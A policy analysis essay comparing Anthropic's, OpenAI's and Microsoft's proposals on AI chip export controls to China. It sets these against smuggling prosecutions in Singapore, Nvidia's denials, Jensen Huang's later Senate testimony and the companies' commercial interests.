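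In November a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies had bought from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At the usual eight AI chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. The case now involves five people and six companies. Tan (2026) writes in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that it came to light after a US investigation into DeepSeek's chip purchases, but the Singapore government says it acted on an anonymous tip-off. DeepSeek may still prove to have received some of the servers, but prosecutors do not seem to have said what Anthropic attributed to them.

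The charges lend some support to Anthropic's proposal for agreements between governments. Singapore had to prosecute a suspected chip-smuggling operation as fraud, with charges mainly for deceiving suppliers and laundering the proceeds. None of the charges police listed in July is for breaking export controls. If Singapore's export rules had matched American ones, prosecutors might have been able to bring charges over the shipments themselves. But Singapore brought the case without any such agreement.

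### "Tall tales"

Nvidia responded within two days of Anthropic's post. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" being smuggled in baby bumps or among lobsters (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any company's interests, and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

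Both seizures happened, though Nvidia was right that nobody had carried an AI server across a border under a dress. Its spokesperson did not address the shell companies or the case in Singapore.

The accusation of self-interest deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic wrote in its April letter that a chip shortage was holding back American AI companies, and that limits on foreign data centres would keep new ones in America. As one of those companies, Anthropic stood to gain if fewer chips went abroad. Nvidia's interest was at least as plain, since the rule threatened its foreign sales. Neither company's motive is evidence of whether smugglers were getting chips into China.

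On 17 May Jensen Huang went further than his spokesperson, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). He argued that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, and that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily. Fortune quotes him as saying that one of the latest systems weighs nearly two tons. That is too heavy to carry in luggage, but a freight company could still ship it with false paperwork. Singapore had charged three men eleven weeks earlier, and its home affairs minister had said publicly that the servers in the case might contain Nvidia chips.

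### Huang's testimony

Huang's public position began to shift in 2026. After smuggling cases in the United States and Taiwan, he urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance when he arrived in Taiwan for the Computex trade show (Techstrong.it, 2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

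This was his first public acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. He therefore knew of at least one investigation when he told Bloomberg there was no evidence. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, weeks after that interview. The investigation did not prove that Megaspeed had diverted chips, but Huang's claim of "no evidence" was much stronger than it needed to be.

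Huang was more careful in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any buyer it thought was passing chips on to China or planning to. The statement doesn't address what Nvidia should have noticed. McGuire cites New York Times reporting that a new Singapore owner took over Megaspeed three weeks after BIS barred sales to China-headquartered companies worldwide, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The purchases needed no licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025.

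Huang has admitted that people are smuggling AI hardware into China, and that they are moving whole computers, which settles the main dispute in Anthropic's favour. If investigators confirm the suspicions about Megaspeed, it will also be a very large example of the shell companies Anthropic warned about. The testimony doesn't support the claims about the baby bump, the lobsters, or DeepSeek and Singapore. Nor does it show that the 1,700-chip threshold was the right thing to worry about, since Megaspeed imported 80 times that number while no threshold was in force. Its case better supports requiring licences for large sales to third countries, which the diffusion rule would have done and which Anthropic also supported.

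### What became of the proposals

The administration abandoned the diffusion rule about two weeks after Anthropic asked it not to pause the rule. This ended the rule's cap system, which Anthropic had wanted to use as an incentive for governments to sign agreements.

The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is stricter than Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold, because even a small order needs approval. Exporters must report even exempt sales to US-owned buyers, Morrison Foerster notes. Former Tier 2 countries such as Poland face looser controls than they did under the diffusion rule.

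Policy has moved closer to what Anthropic wanted on remote access than on any other issue. The November rule restricts large-scale rental to Chinese companies through US licensing, without relying on agreements with foreign governments. It came almost 19 months after the April letter. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, named smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls when he opened Huang's hearing (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

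It is unclear whether BIS has the capacity to enforce all this. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The government relied on Nvidia to count Megaspeed's chips. McGuire thinks the hearings showed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies, and Huang now says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for more funding for BIS.

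The restriction on H20 sales that Anthropic wanted lasted about three months. When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but objected to the decision to allow H20 sales again. Its argument was about legal sales and did not mention smuggling. Newer models do better when they can use more computing power on each question, and a chip's memory speed limits how much they can use. Huawei made chips with more processing power than the H20, but it struggled to produce enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed.

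Huang had argued that if Nvidia stayed out of China, Huawei would take its place. Anthropic replied that selling American chips would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which gave some support to Anthropic's view and also made the reversal less damaging than Anthropic had feared. The administration later approved the much more powerful H200.

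## OpenAI's three-tier proposal and the positions of other companies

A week after Anthropic's March letter, OpenAI sent the same White House office its own proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the filing, which is mostly about other subjects, such as copyright and state AI laws. His aim in the three or so pages on export controls was broader than Anthropic's. He wanted to keep chips from China, but he also wanted America to be "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would build on American AI.

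OpenAI (2025) described its approach as applying a "commercial growth lens". The filing treats every country except China and its few allies as the total market, and the countries that would rather build AI on "democratic rails" as the part America can hope to win.

### Who goes in which tier

OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but change which countries belonged in each. The rule placed a country in Tier 2 unless BIS had a reason to put it elsewhere, whereas OpenAI would place a country in Tier II only if it had a history of failing to stop controlled chips or other US technology from reaching Tier III. Tier I would include American allies, and other countries that posed a relatively low risk of diversion and committed to "democratic AI", which Lehane describes as using AI in ways that promote more freedoms for citizens. Tier III would be China and a small group of countries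 aligned with it.

Under these definitions, an authoritarian government with a clean record and no interest in democratic AI fits neither Tier I nor Tier II. This could easily have come up in the Gulf, where OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi two months later. Lehane also gives a second definition of Tier III, every country under a US arms embargo, which covers a different group of countries.

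Data centres in Tier I would have to meet security conditions. The filing says these "could include":

- no dealings with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, and no work on their missions;
- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and no models that violate users' privacy;
- control by a company with its headquarters in a Tier I country;
- up-to-date cybersecurity, staff security and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

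Lehane also wanted to abolish the caps on how many chips a country could receive. He lists this under Tier I, where it would help only the countries moving up into it, because the original Tier 1 never had caps. But he introduces the Tier II measures with "in addition to the steps above", so he may have meant to end the caps for Tier II as well.

A buyer in a Tier II country could get advanced chips by meeting the Tier I conditions and adding further safeguards against diversion. One of those conditions is control by a Tier I company, so, read literally, the proposal would let an American-owned data centre in Malaysia qualify while the country was in Tier II, but not a Malaysian-owned one. Malaysia could move up to Tier I by adopting democratic AI principles and managing diversion better. Lehane wanted the US to judge this through a transparent process and to help governments improve their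 security, but he proposed no criteria or timetable.

The further safeguards include hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip to help enforce limits on its location or use. One design checks location by timing how long the chip takes to sign and return a message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. The check would detect a chip smuggled into China but not one that a Chinese company was renting abroad.

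Lehane wanted the government to encourage companies to develop such mechanisms for future use. Congress has since considered going further with the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop diversion by making companies verify where their chips are. The bill was moving through Congress in April 2026, when a House committee advanced a group of other export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

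For Tier III, the filing suggests extending controls to chips needed for large-scale inference (running trained models) and reinforcement learning, and to components for making AI chips and data centres. Lehane doesn't name the H20, but it was the obvious candidate for such controls. OpenAI's position was therefore close to Anthropic's, though OpenAI said only that the government "could" extend the controls.

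### What would have changed for Poland

The diffusion rule and OpenAI's plan treated Poland differently. Poland belongs to NATO and has no publicly known record of leaking AI chips to China, but the diffusion rule put it in Tier 2, with the usual cap of about 50,000 H100s. OpenAI's plan would have moved it to Tier I, with no cap, once it committed to democratic AI. Polish companies could then have run their own data centres under the security conditions.

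The cap was looser than it sounds. In its early 2025 blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft mentions a $700 million expansion of its Polish data centres. If Microsoft had spent all of that on H100s at the price Anthropic gave, it would have bought about 30,000. That would have used three-fifths of Poland's allowance, unless Microsoft became a validated end user with its own allowance. The cap would probably have mattered more to the next company that wanted to build there.

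### Whether past leaks predict future ones

Smugglers can get around OpenAI's test by moving to another country. For example, the Super Micro case involved a company in Bangkok, but a year before the charges, officials judging Thailand by its record would probably have had little reason to put it in Tier II. By the time they had a reason, the servers were gone.

Some leaks have little to do with any country's record. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials worried in June 2026 that Chinese companies had used a gap in the rules to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, which can be in any country. And if SemiAnalysis is right that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, no system of tiers for foreign countries would address that source.

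OpenAI could reply that the tier is only the first filter, because data centres in Tier I would still have to meet the security conditions. That is reasonable, and the condition on corporate control might have stopped Megaspeed if officials had looked into who really owned it. But nothing on the Tier I list requires anyone to check that the chips are still in the building. The filing proposes safeguards that would help, such as location checks, only for Tier II, where officials already expect trouble. Requiring location checks everywhere would be better, assuming they work and are cheap.

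Using a country's record also has some merit. BIS has limited staff, and reviewing Polish applications leaves it less time to investigate suspicious buyers in Malaysia. Governments that risk losing Tier I status would have a reason to police their own exporters. The filing would need to define what counts as a failure, though. Singapore prosecuted a suspected chip-smuggling operation. If that case put Singapore in Tier II, other governments might decide it was safer not to look for smuggling.

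### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| Subject | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, March and April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country caps | Abolish them | Keep them, but allow more chips for Tier 2 countries that sign agreements |
| No-licence threshold | No mention | Lower it from 1,700 H100s |
| Money for BIS | No request | More money for enforcement |
| Hardware checks | Develop them, and possibly require them in Tier II | Not among its main requests |
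| Remote access | No military or intelligence work for Tier III countries | Agreements in which high-risk countries act against remote access for China |
| Chips such as the H20 | Suggests controls on chips for inference and reinforcement learning | Restrict the H20 |
| Spreading US technology | A main aim | Less important than keeping data centres in America |

Anthropic said more than OpenAI about how to catch smugglers. OpenAI relied on sorting countries into the right tiers but didn't ask for the staff BIS would need to do that or to check the conditions. Its condition on remote access was also narrow, because Alibaba could have rented chips for an ordinary commercial model without doing military work. However, Lehane's statement that Tier III countries should not have access to "democratic AI systems" might cover that.

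OpenAI was stronger on hardware, because working location checks could have shown within minutes whether most of Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Southeast Asia. A cap limits the damage if every other check fails, but it also limits honest buyers in countries such as Poland, so the choice on caps depends on how one weighs smuggling against goodwill.

### Microsoft's middle position

Microsoft agreed with OpenAI about caps and with Anthropic about enforcement. In its post, Microsoft supported the diffusion rule's requirement that chips go to secure, certified data centres, and asked for the Commerce Department to have enough resources to speed up approvals and act against "unlawful chip diversion". It objected to putting friendly countries in Tier 2 and limiting how much American companies can build there. It said customers in those countries had begun to worry that they would not be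 able to buy enough computing power later.

Microsoft's list of friends of the United States includes Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, as well as Singapore and Indonesia, which BIS now regards as likely transit points for smuggled chips. This suggests that a country's friendship with the United States is a poor guide to its smuggling risk. It doesn't refute Microsoft's position, because the company wanted to keep the checks on data centres.

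Microsoft's prediction about China looks weaker. The company called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector because it expected countries short of American chips to turn to Chinese suppliers, but Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's that China would have had few chips to spare. The argument may become more persuasive if Chinese production grows.

The November 2026 rule suits Microsoft better than most buyers in the five added countries, thanks to its exemption for US-owned ones.

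### OpenAI since March 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded much less sure about chip controls than his company had in its filing. At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, he was asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer AI chips were reaching China. He said, "My instinct is that doesn't work." Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025), which carries CNBC's account, also reports his reasons, which were that the government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or "find other workarounds".

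In *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*, Buntz (2025) presents the remark as a claim that export controls don't work, which slightly overstates what Altman said. Altman doubted that the controls would be enough, and someone can share that doubt and still support them. So far he has been more right about workarounds, such as smuggling and remote access, than about factories.

After that, OpenAI talked less about chips and more about electricity. In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, Lehane (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51, and he asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* that a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 had one line on strengthening export controls and did not mention China.

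Stan was relaying a Politico report of 20 October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits. Supporters of new chip restrictions in Congress had been counting on OpenAI to help attach them to the annual defence bill. One congressional aide said OpenAI's officials used to be "with us on this" but their position was now "a bit more fuzzy". A lobbyist explained that there was "no appetite to challenge the president". The sources were anonymous, and the aide at least seems to have wanted OpenAI's support, so these accounts may be somewhat one-sided.

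OpenAI's staff seem to have been unsure too. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that after a news story about the company's changing stance, the researcher Noam Brown asked in an internal channel, "What is our policy on chip exports?"

OpenAI's position then seems to have changed again. On 13 November, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was backing an initiative in Congress against China's access to AI chips. This was less than four weeks after the Politico story and three days before BIS made its remote access rule public. It is unclear whether OpenAI had changed its mind, responded to the criticism, or never really dropped its support.

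Anthropic has been more consistent. Stan reports that it supports several of the chip bills and that in September 2026 it left a major technology trade group that was trying to soften them.

### Commercial interests

Each of these companies would gain from the policy it recommends. Microsoft sells cloud services from data centres in the countries it wanted to free from caps, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI sells AI systems and wanted more countries to build on American ones. In its filing, OpenAI also calls for a global ban on Huawei's chips and a ban in Tier I data centres on Chinese models that violate privacy. It describes DeepSeek, a direct competitor, as "state-controlled" without giving evidence.

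American labs also compete with Chinese buyers for chips. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer controlled chips to American customers before selling them to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Any American company short of chips would have benefited. OpenAI has since asked the US government to secure computing power in advance, comparing this to the national petroleum reserve. AI companies would gain a large customer if the government bought that computing power from them.

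The objection has become stronger as Chinese models have improved. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big US labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights cut into their commercial lead. Chip controls could help them keep that lead. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between US and Chinese models through 2027.

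But a wider gap is also the aim of the security case. If Chinese models are dangerous in the way Amodei fears, controls that hold them back will protect both Americans and Anthropic's revenue. The profit doesn't make the danger less real. Readers can't settle the matter by comparing motives either, because Nvidia profits from the opposite policy.

A company's interests should affect how much readers trust its claims, especially those that outsiders cannot check, such as Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips or a lab's private view of how far behind its Chinese rivals are. Those interests matter much less for arguments that anyone can test, such as whether ten shell companies could each have bought 1,700 chips.

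A company's interests don't predict its position very well either. Stan reports that Nvidia finalised a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. These deals would give OpenAI a good reason not to annoy Nvidia, and may help explain OpenAI's silence. But Altman had voiced his doubts six months before the investment was final, and Anthropic kept supporting the bills even though Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic.
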